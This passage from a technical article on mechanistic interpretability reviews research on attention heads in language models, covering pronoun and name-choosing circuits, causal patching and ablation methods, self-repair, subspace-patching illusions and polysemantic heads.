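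*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the result of an automated search of this kind in the smallest GPT-2 model, using sentences like the one about Dave. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 (layer 4, head 3 and layer 6, head 0, counting from zero) attend to the name. A feed-forward network then processes the information at the word "is", and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and promote the right pronoun. The prediction of "he" therefore depends on two heads that don't attend to "Dave".

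### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, intervened on heads in GPT-2 using prompts with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If "she" is the nurse, "was caring" is a natural continuation. If "she" is the farmer, "was screaming" makes more sense. Their measure of how the model interprets the pronoun is

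y = p(was screaming) / p(was caring)

Changing "she" to "he" should raise y if the model assumes that nurses are women and farmers are men. The *total effect* of the change is

y(he) / y(she) − 1

Suppose "was screaming" is half as likely as "was caring" after "she", and the two are equally likely after "he". The ratio y of the first probability to the second is then 0.5 for "she" and 1 for "he", so the total effect is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. Vig and colleagues measured the part of this effect that goes through one head, the *indirect effect*, by keeping "she" in the text but giving the head the attention weights it would have had for "he". If this raises y from 0.5 to 0.6, the head's indirect effect is 0.6/0.5 − 1 = 0.2.

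This intervention swaps a head's attention weights and leaves its value vectors unchanged. Since the pronoun is the last word of the prompt, the vectors at "nurse" and "farmer" are the same with either pronoun, and the swap mainly changes how much each noun contributes to the head's output at the pronoun. This tests whether it matters which noun the head attends to, which plotting the same weights can't do.

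In the smallest GPT-2 model, Vig and colleagues matched the effect of swapping the weights of all 144 heads by swapping those of only ten. They added the heads one at a time, always choosing the one that increased the effect most, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, partly cancelling the contribution of the ten when all 144 were swapped.

The effects were also fairly small. The average total effect was 0.25 after Vig and colleagues excluded sentences where the effect was weak or went the wrong way, and about 0.12 across all 160 sentences. The effect was larger in bigger models, reaching 1.05 on the selected sentences in the largest GPT-2.

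Vig and colleagues then checked where the three heads with the largest indirect effects attend in the nurse sentence. Head 5-10 attends from the pronoun "she" to the stereotypical candidate, "nurse". Head 5-8 attends to the words just after that candidate, and head 4-6 attends to the other candidate. Vig had picked out head 5-10 by eye a year earlier, in the example with the doctor and the nurse, and the experiment adds evidence that the model's output depends on it. This isn't evidence that the head finds correct antecedents, because the prompts end before the continuation that would settle who "she" is.

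### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues used 15 templates to generate sentences with a clear correct continuation. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The smallest GPT-2 model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

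Starting from the output, they used path patching to find the heads that directly affect the prediction, then the heads that affect those, and so on. In the order in which the model uses them, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Two induction heads send a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "John".
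2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* attend to the second "John" and pick up this signal. (S stands for the subject, John.) What they write changes the queries of the heads in the next step, so that these heads attend less to "John".
3. Also at "to", *name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The three name movers give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads also copy the name, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of names through each head's OV matrices and converted the results into logits. For each name mover, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So there is evidence for correspondence, content and dependence. Specificity is more doubtful, because most of the name movers also help to predict repeated sequences of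 random tokens.

The S-inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the word "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first occurred. To distinguish these, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. When the outputs came from sentences in which the two names had swapped places in the opening clause, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". When the outputs came from sentences with a random repeated name in the same position, it fell only to 2.45. All their results of this kind roughly fit

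logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

where p is 1 if the signal gives the original position and −1 if it gives the other name's position, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the signal gives the original name, a random name or the other name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity.

The full circuit has 26 heads. In a test they call *faithfulness*, Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads outside it, and also ablated the 26 heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would still have contained the information that one name is repeated. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.

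The 87% applies only to attention heads, because the feed-forward networks stayed intact, and the model can't do the task if all of those after the first layer are removed. Faithfulness also doesn't single out one circuit. A smaller version came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, although it left out the backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are removed, and the heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. (One of those is the copy-suppression head, head 7 of layer 10.)

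The task resembles pronoun resolution because the model must select one of several people mentioned earlier and bring information about that person to the point of prediction. But the model can succeed just by detecting which name is repeated, without using gender, number or the meaning of the sentence. If the text had "he gave a drink to" instead of "John gave a drink to", the duplicate-token heads would have no repeated name to detect. The model would first have to work out that "he" is John, and no step in the circuit does this.

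Wang and colleagues showed how much the model relies on repetition by repeating the other name as well. For example, they added a sentence about Mary having a good day before the one in which John gives away some milk. The correct answer was still "Mary", but the model preferred "John" in 23% of such cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John.

Researchers still use the task to test new methods of finding circuits. For example, *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses it along with a task in which the model predicts "he" or "she" after an occupation.

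### Swapping heads between Winograd sentences

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) ran the closest causal test of pronoun resolution itself in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. They mainly studied ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses the same 64 heads in every layer. One of their Winograd pairs is "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and the same sentence ending in "available". They masked the pronoun and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two names in its place.

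The model chose the right name in both sentences of a pair 31.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for people. Yamakoshi and colleagues took the pairs it got right and swapped the activity of one head at a time between the two sentences. This had a significant effect for 23 of the 64 heads. Heads 8 and 11 first move information from "successful" or "available" to other parts of the sentence, such as the comma. Heads 45 and 53 then move it to the two names, and in the last layer head 60 attends from the masked pronoun to one of them.

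Head 60 attends from a pronoun to its antecedent and affects the model's answer, which is what researchers had hoped to find in the 2017 pictures. But the swap that identifies its role is made at the names, where the information from "successful" or "available" has already arrived. Head 60 is therefore the last step in resolving the pronoun, and much of the processing happens elsewhere in the model.

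Yamakoshi and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they replaced the key word with a synonym, which had no significant effect. In the other, they wrote versions in which grammar alone determined the pronoun's referent, such as "They tried to call George but … weren't" and the same sentence with "wasn't". In these versions, information went more directly from the verb to the pronoun. Different heads may therefore matter for different pronouns, depending on what determines the referent.

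A model can predict the right pronoun without working out whom it refers to. In an example from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, by Katharina Trinley and colleagues, the text calls a technician "they" and then a customer "she". When the text returns to the technician, a model that retrieves the technician's pronoun should write "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun would write "she", and one that follows stereotypes would write "he". Trinley and colleagues found signs of all three mechanisms in the models they examined, and a combination of them accounted for 91% to 99.5% of predictions. According to their analysis of heads, retrieved and stereotypical pronouns share a route through relatively few heads, while repetition of the latest pronoun involves heads spread more widely. A head that raises the probability of the right pronoun may therefore only be repeating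 a recent word.

### The plural-reference circuit

*A Circuit for Plural Reference*, by Anh Dang, Rick Nouwen and Massimo Poesio (September 2026), describes a head that looks much like the ones in the 2017 pictures. Their main model is Qwen3-1.7B, a decoder with 28 layers of 16 heads each. It tends to continue "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with "them", because Mary and her sister form a natural group. If "sister" is replaced with "bike", "her" is the better continuation, since people don't usually wave at bikes.

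Dang and colleagues generated 300 sentences of each kind and kept those "sister" sentences for which the model did predict a plural pronoun. (They don't report how many that was.) They then patched activity from the "bike" sentences into the "sister" sentences and measured the percentage change in the probability of the plural pronoun:

change = 100 × (P_patched − P_original) / P_original

They named the heads after their apparent functions. The table separates what they found by patching from what they inferred from attention patterns. L23H12 means layer 23, head 12.

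| Head | Name | Result of patching | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| L23H12, L23H13 | Pronoun selection | Largest effects in layer 23, the only layer whose attention directly affects the output | From "at" to "Mary" and "sister", or only to "Mary" in the "bike" sentences |
| L17H9 | Plurality formation | Largest effect on the values that the selection heads copy from "sister" | From "at" to all of "Mary and her sister", but only as far as "her" in the "bike" sentences |
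| L13H6 | Pronoun interpretation | An effect of around 25% | From "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John" |

The evidence is strongest for the selection heads. Patching shows that the prediction depends on them, and their attention changes as expected if they were choosing antecedents. The more they attend to "sister" relative to "Mary", the more the model prefers the plural (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two heads). But these correlations pool both kinds of sentence, so they may largely reflect the overall difference between "sister" and "bike" sentences.

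Dang and colleagues also patched the selection heads' queries, keys and values separately. Changing the query at "at" made no difference, but changing the keys and values at "sister" greatly reduced the probability of "them". So the prediction of "them" depends on information at the position of "sister". This information could be that Mary and her sister form a group, as Dang and colleagues suggest. It could also be just that a sister is a person, because the patched vectors differ in everything that distinguishes a sister from a bike.

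The argument for L17H9 has a gap because the attention pattern that Dang and colleagues describe can't show what the head contributes at "sister", where patching found an effect. The pattern is from "at", several words later. In a decoder, tokens can't receive information from later ones, so the value vector at "sister" can depend only on what earlier heads write at that position. If the head sent information about the group through "at", we would also expect changing the selection heads' query there to have an effect, but it didn't.

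The same attention patterns appeared with a second sentence template. Dang and colleagues also report that the circuit generalises to Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 Medium. Their figures for Qwen3-0.6B show all three types of head, but those for GPT-2 Medium show only selection and formation heads, so the head that links pronouns to their antecedents has the least support from other models. Dang and colleagues are also uncertain whether the circuit is "fully unique to coreference", and they can't yet explain the strong effect of a late feed-forward network.

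### How L13H6 compares with the 2017 heads

The evidence of correspondence is somewhat better for L13H6 than for the heads that Vaswani and colleagues showed. In their example, "law" was the only noun before "its", so any simple rule would have found it. In the sentence about John and Mary, picking the nearest name works only for "her" and picking the first name works only for "he", so no single rule based on position gives both links. Picking the nearest person of the right gender would give both, however, and Dang and colleagues don't report how often the head finds the antecedent or compare it with any rule. When they added "them" to the end of the prompt, the head attended from it to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister".

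Nobody has tested what L13H6 copies, so the content claim is as open as it was in 2017. Wang and colleagues' test for name movers would be a reasonable starting point, but it would need changes because a pronoun head might copy gender or number instead of a name.

Patching L13H6 had an effect of around 25%, which shows that the model depends on something the head does in these sentences. Vaswani and colleagues didn't intervene on their heads, so they have no such evidence. But the effect doesn't come from the links that gave L13H6 its name, from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John". Dang and colleagues found considerable effects only when they patched at the last word or at the word that differed between the sentences. "Her" comes before "sister" or "bike", so the head's output at "her" is identical in both sentences, and swapping it can't change anything. "He" comes later, but it refers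 to John in both. They also made pairs that differed in "and" or "with", but "her" means Mary in both of those too. The experiment therefore can't show that the model depends on these links, and Dang and colleagues rightly call the head's role as a map of coreference a hypothesis.

There is still no evidence of specificity for either. Dang and colleagues used sentences that all have nearly the same form, so their results don't show what L13H6 does in ordinary text.

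A more direct test of whether the model depends on a head would force the head to attend from a pronoun to the wrong person, and check whether the model then treats that person as the antecedent. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on four heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that attend from verbs to their subjects. In "The woman by the window is", they forced the heads to attend from "is" only to "window". If the model relied on these heads to identify the subject, it should prefer "dusty" to "amused" as the next word.

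They scored the model's preference on a scale where 1 means that it behaves as if "woman" were the only noun and 0 as if "window" were. Over 46 such sentences, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. These heads did not clearly matter more than others. When Timkey and Linzen repeatedly resampled the sentences and compared the four heads with four random ones, the random heads had the larger effect 12% of the time. On a broader measure based on the probabilities of all possible next words, this happened only 3.5% of the time. The heads seem to have some influence, but the model can probably get most of the information about the subject elsewhere.

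## Why causal tests of a head can mislead

Researchers can remove almost any single head from a trained model without much effect on its performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested this on BERT and on the large version of the 2017 Transformer, which has 16 heads in each attention block instead of eight. They set the output of one head at a time to zero, without the further training that Voita and colleagues used in their pruning study. Only eight of the 96 encoder heads in the translation model changed its BLEU score significantly, and removing four of those eight improved it. The full model scored 36.05, and the largest drop from removing one head was 0.53. (With 96 heads and a significance threshold of 1%, one of the eight could easily be chance.)

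They also reduced whole attention blocks to their single best head. In BERT, doing this in any layer did not significantly affect performance on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Most blocks of the translation model also worked adequately with one head. The main exception was the last block through which the decoder attends to the source sentence. Reducing it to one head lowered the score by 13.56 points, compared with 1.55 points for the block before it.

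Heads that seem unnecessary when removed one at a time can still matter, because deleting many of them together harms the model. Michel and colleagues removed heads from all over a model, starting with those that seemed least important. They could delete about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance suffered noticeably, and after that it dropped sharply.

Part of the explanation is that removing a head that only helped with pronouns would barely change the BLEU score. But a small effect can also mislead on a test made up entirely of pronouns, because the rest of the model responds to the removal.

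### Self-repair

In GPT-2, Wang and colleagues found backup name movers, heads that take over when the regular name movers are removed. Removing the regular name movers therefore lowers the model's performance by less than they had contributed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects of each layer. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted word. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond.

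For most layers and prompts, the total effect of replacing a layer's output was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement also disrupts later layers that use that output. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

These experiments replaced whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define it as

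self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "he", and an experimenter replaces its output with something irrelevant. With invented numbers, the logit might change like this:

| Contribution to the logit of "he" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| A later head | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A later feed-forward network | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 9.7 | 9.7 |
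| Rescaling | – | 0.1 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.8 |

The direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who looked only at the model's output would underestimate the head's direct effect by more than half.

Researchers have observed the mechanism behind each of the changes that make up the 0.3. The later head is a backup. The feed-forward network was *erasing* part of what the head had written, and it now subtracts less because there is less to erase. The rescaling comes from the model's final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. A head that helps to predict the right word usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shortens the stream. Dividing by a smaller number then makes everything left about 1% larger in this example.

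In some models nothing comes after the last attention heads except this rescaling. If r is the old length of the stream divided by the new one, Rushing and Nanda show that removing such a head changes the logit by

(r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and r = 1.03. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.3 − 0.515, or about −0.2, so a 3% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. On average, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, although the researchers treat this figure as a rough indication.

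"Self-repair" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the rescaling would happen in any model with a normalisation step, and there is little reason to think that models learn to cope with missing heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

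A backup head may simply respond to the same signal as the regular name movers, and do nothing if an earlier head has already copied the name. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. GPT-2's backup name movers copy names in some ordinary texts, and they also copied names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the regular name movers normally receive.

Erasure also happens in unmodified models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When they strengthened or weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. They studied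 whole layers rather than single heads, and GPT-2 didn't show the pattern, but in models that do, removing a head may well also remove part of a correction.

Rushing and Nanda found that the size of self-repair varied enormously from one token to the next, even for the same head, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying their results by a standard factor. Self-repair sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to undergo self-repair, though Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal. They argue that the most important heads in a circuit usually still stand out, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. Borderline heads are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

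An experimenter can also hold later components at their original values so that they can't respond, as in path patching. In the table, this would give a drop of 0.5 instead of 0.2. The larger number is the head's direct contribution in the intact model, and the smaller one is how much worse the model does without the head, so the smaller number alone doesn't show that the head does nothing.

### Damage from the removal itself

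Removing a head by setting its output to zero can also make it look more important than it is, because the zero may disturb later layers in ways unrelated to the head's function. If researchers test only one skill, they can mistake this general damage for a specific loss of that skill.

For example, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, zeroed heads in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. The prompts covered factual questions and five kinds of simple problem: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. For each kind, Quirke picked the five heads whose removal caused the largest drop on those problems relative to the other prompts.

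Removing the five arithmetic heads of Mistral 7B lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by 0.951, so their probability typically fell to about 39% of its original value. Removing them did just as much damage, 0.953, on one of the other kinds of prompt, but anyone who tested only arithmetic would miss this and probably call them arithmetic heads. The evidence for a specific function is much stronger for the model's five date heads, whose removal caused a loss of 0.901 on dates and no more than 0.068 on any other kind of prompt tested. Even so, they could be important for many kinds of text that weren't tested.

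Zeroing a head's output can shorten the residual stream, and replacing the output with something more natural reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rushing and Nanda compared three methods on a head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shortened the residual stream on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resampled ablation on 90.66%. For a head in the model's last layer, zeroing sometimes raised the logit of the right word even though the head's own contribution was positive. Zeroing can therefore hide a contribution as well as exaggerate one. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm's rescaling fixed.

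Resampling also has a drawback, because it inserts information from the other text. If a pronoun head's output comes from a text about a woman, the model loses the evidence for "he" and also gains evidence for "she", so the result depends on which text the experimenter draws. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts because single replacements gave very noisy results, a problem that mean ablation avoids.

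Any of these methods may also give the head an output that could never occur alongside the rest of the model's activity, so agreement between methods is valuable. If zeroing a head changes the model's behavior but neither mean nor resampled ablation does, the head probably supplies a nearly constant output that later layers need but that carries little information about the text.

### Patching along one direction

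A head's output can combine several kinds of information, such as gender and number, so researchers sometimes patch only part of a component's activity. They choose a direction, v, which is a vector of length 1, and change how far the activity extends along it. If a and b are the component's activity on texts A and B, patching from A into B gives

b + (v · a − v · b) v

The patch changes only the component along v. If v represents gender, the patch should change the gender and nothing else.

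Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can have exactly the expected effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x and returns the same number. It has three hidden units, with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0. Only unit 3 carries x to the output.

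Suppose an experimenter patches from the input 5 into the input 1, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The difference in unit 1 has activated unit 2, while unit 3, which actually carries the input, still has the value 1. The experimenter could wrongly take this output as proof that the network keeps its input along the chosen direction.

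Makelov and colleagues then found what they regard as the same problem in GPT-2 when it chooses between two names. The feed-forward network in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the last name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov's team used an automatic search that adjusts a direction until patching along it makes the model favour the other name. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100% the model would on average have no preference between the names, and a negative number means the patch strengthened its original preference.

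| What they patched | Logit difference removed |
|---|---|
| All hidden units of the feed-forward network | −8% |
| One direction in those units | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward network had a large effect, while patching the whole network had almost none, which is a warning sign. Removing the disconnected part of the direction, which can't influence the output on its own, also eliminated most of the effect. In the same test, the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect, and the researchers consider it a genuine representation of the names' positions.

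A feed-forward network in GPT-2 has many disconnected directions because it turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so it must discard at least 2,304 dimensions. A head turns 64 numbers into 768, so its output matrix doesn't have to discard any. The same problem is therefore less likely for heads, but still possible, because later layers may not use everything a head writes.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because unit 3 in the toy network would also fail it. When they remove the disconnected part of unit 3's direction and patch from 5 into 1, the output is only 1.8.

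Their calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1, which weakens the patch. At full length, the output would be 5 and unit 3 would pass the test. But the misleading direction would also pass, because only one direction affects the output in a network with a single output. The toy network therefore can't establish whether the test works, but it illustrates how a dormant route can produce the expected output.

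Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch behind the 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several components contribute to the choice of name, so patching one can matter without changing the answer. Three effects of this size would be enough to change it.

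The result for the whole feed-forward network seems more important than either argument. Replacing all of the network's activity with its activity on the other sentence didn't move the model towards the other name. Makelov and colleagues accept that the network could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but think this is unlikely to be the general explanation. Even if the network did contain two such signals, the patch would not show what the network contributes on ordinary text.

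### Moving a head's activity to another prompt

Suppose a head passes several causal tests. Researchers may still be wrong about what its activity represents. Quirke examined this by separating four questions about the heads in the three chat models:

- *Necessity:* does removing the head damage one kind of problem more than the others?
- *Decodability:* can a simple classifier tell from the head's activity which calculation the prompt asks for?
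- *Repair:* after removing the head, does restoring its original activity in the same prompt undo the damage?
- *Transfer:* does moving its activity into a prompt that asks for a different calculation make the model perform the original one?

The clock-time problems in Qwen2.5 7B show why the last question matters. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. The most important of the five was head 0 of layer 0. Restoring its activity at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage caused by its removal, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. These results could suggest that the head passes on whether to add or subtract hours, but they don't establish it.

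Quirke then copied the head's activity from a prompt that required adding hours into one that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely. In a control where both prompts required the same operation, it rose by 1.338. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The head's activity must therefore carry something more general about the source prompt, though the first result alone would have looked like a successful transfer of addition. A more general signal makes sense for a head in the first layer, whose only input is the words and their positions.

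Restoring the activity of other heads repaired nearly all the damage in their own prompts, but transferring that activity to another prompt had little or no effect. In the table, a repair of 1 means restoring the head's activity at the prompt undid all the damage. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the source prompt's answer.

| Model and problem | Head | Repair | Effect of transfer |
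|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

None of the heads or groups of heads that passed the repair test at the prompt also passed the transfer test. However, this result comes from a single-author preprint that used 25 prompts for each kind of problem. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem, and most of the head results lack confidence intervals.

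It is also unclear whether the test could have detected a successful transfer. Quirke checked the method on a function vector, a known representation of a task. Adding it to Qwen raised the success rate on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the requested operation, raising its success rate from 0.04 to 0.94, but only one of the three training runs produced a signal suitable for the test. Neither check tested whether transferring a head's activity could override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model. The failures may therefore be due to limits of the test as much as to properties of the heads.

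Transfer is a fair requirement if the claim is that a head's activity carries an instruction such as "add", since an instruction should work in more than one prompt. Even then, a single head may be too weak to override the rest of the prompt. Removing L0H5 lowered the log-probability of the right answer by only about 0.12, so its activity alone would be unlikely to make Llama answer a different question. Weakness is a less convincing explanation for Mistral's five date heads. Removing them together lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.901, but transferring their activity together changed the log-probability of the source answer by only −0.006.

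For many other functions, we shouldn't expect the computation itself to transfer. When an induction head completes "Marie" with "Curie", its output carries information about "Curie", while the ability to find and copy the name is in its weights. Moving the output to another text should make "Curie" more likely there, but shouldn't make the model perform induction. Quirke treats transfer as evidence for a reusable computation, but doesn't claim that a head has no function if its computation doesn't transfer.

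A test of a pronoun head needs a similar prediction, based on what the head is supposed to copy. If the head's output at "he" identifies the antecedent as the first man mentioned, moving that output to a sentence where "he" refers to the second man should make the model treat the first as the antecedent. Moving it between sentences where "he" already refers to the first man should have little effect on which man the model treats as the antecedent. Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they patched the S-inhibition heads with outputs from sentences whose names had swapped places, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Their sentences were otherwise almost identical, so the result doesn't show that the signal would work in a differently worded text.

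## Heads with several functions and functions spread over several heads

Testing one head at a time works best if each function belongs to a single head that has no other function. This condition fails for a *polysemantic head*, which performs several unrelated functions on different inputs. It would also fail under *attention superposition*, the hypothesis that several heads share a function so that no single head shows it clearly.

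Researchers borrowed both ideas from the study of neurons, the individual units of a feed-forward network. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on neurons that respond to a mixture of things, such as academic citations and Korean text. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream. If the vector is (1, 1) and the activity is 2, the neuron adds (2, 2) whether the text is a citation or Korean, so later layers can distinguish the two only from the output of other neurons.

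A head can write in many directions, so it doesn't have this problem. It could add (2, 0) when it joins the two halves of a year and (0, 2) when it finds an antecedent. A later component that uses only the second number would get information about the pronoun but not about the year. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. The specificity claim would be false of such a head, but the head might still handle pronouns well.

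Sharing a function between heads isn't necessarily superposition either. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the term only when a layer performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. They cite an artificial example with five functions in two heads. Eight heads that all do induction, as in Singh and colleagues' small model, wouldn't qualify. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for models to divide up a function, arguing that splitting the information about a relation across heads reduces interference.

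### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues' clearest example of a polysemantic head is the line-width head, an early-layer head that also joins split years and split words. To measure a line, it attends from one line break to the previous one, and heads in the previous layer help by counting characters. Measuring lines, joining years and joining words accounted for most of the passages they examined, and the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours.

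This is convincing, though Luger and colleagues describe a more direct test that nobody has run yet. The test would be to replace the head with three new ones, each with a single function, and check that together they reproduce the original's output. Even the rule for years, which has an unexpected cut-off at 1986, isn't fully understood.

The *answer-selection head* may be the opposite case, with only one function although it seems to have many. Earlier work had found that it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The ordinary passages where it attends most strongly contain no such questions, and its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud. Its OV circuit always copies what is at the attended position. Its QK circuit seems to match content the model has marked as relevant with the position where the model is about to produce it. Luger and colleagues saw this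 pattern in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment-classification task and a dialogue between two speakers.

Each of these cases involves different features, which could mean that the head has several jobs with a similar structure. Luger and colleagues passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked relevant content of some kind, so the head treats them as similar even though they were almost unrelated to "correct answer" in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has one general job, but they aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

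The number of functions a head has depends partly on how broadly one describes them. "Repeats whatever is relevant" covers all three examples, but it would also cover a name mover or a retrieval head. A description is not much use for deciding whether a head is polysemantic unless it rules something out.

Luger and colleagues understand part of how their *same-set suppression* head works. This head attended to the foreign city in 98% of their test sentences. They computed its query vector for each country and its key vector for each city, then subtracted each group's average from its vectors. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign.

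The head therefore seems to lower the scores of a country's own cities more than it raises the foreign city's score. If the foreign city scores 0 and the four others score −3 each, softmax gives the foreign city 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.05), or 83%, of the attention that goes to cities. This may be one reason why the head is hard to interpret on ordinary text, since lowering the scores of some tokens doesn't determine which others will get the attention. In a passage about basketball, the head attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for.

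This is also the head from the Zambia passage, where an earlier head had written Zambian features at the word "a". The pair of features that contributed most to the score from "Ivory" to "a" was one for Ivory Coast and one for Zambia. Luger and colleagues also replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places. Lusaka, the Zambian capital, gave a weight of 0.10, close to the 0.08 for Zambia itself, as expected if the head avoids matching places. But the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, far below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast, so being a different country from Zambia evidently isn't enough to explain the original weight.

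### A survey of every head in GPT-2

These heads are case studies, and Luger and colleagues don't estimate how common each type is. The best-known estimate comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which examines all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Kissane and colleagues trained one for each layer. They joined the outputs of the layer's 12 heads, with 64 numbers each, into one vector z of 768 numbers, and approximated it as

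z ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and f_i is its strength, which is zero for most features. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer.

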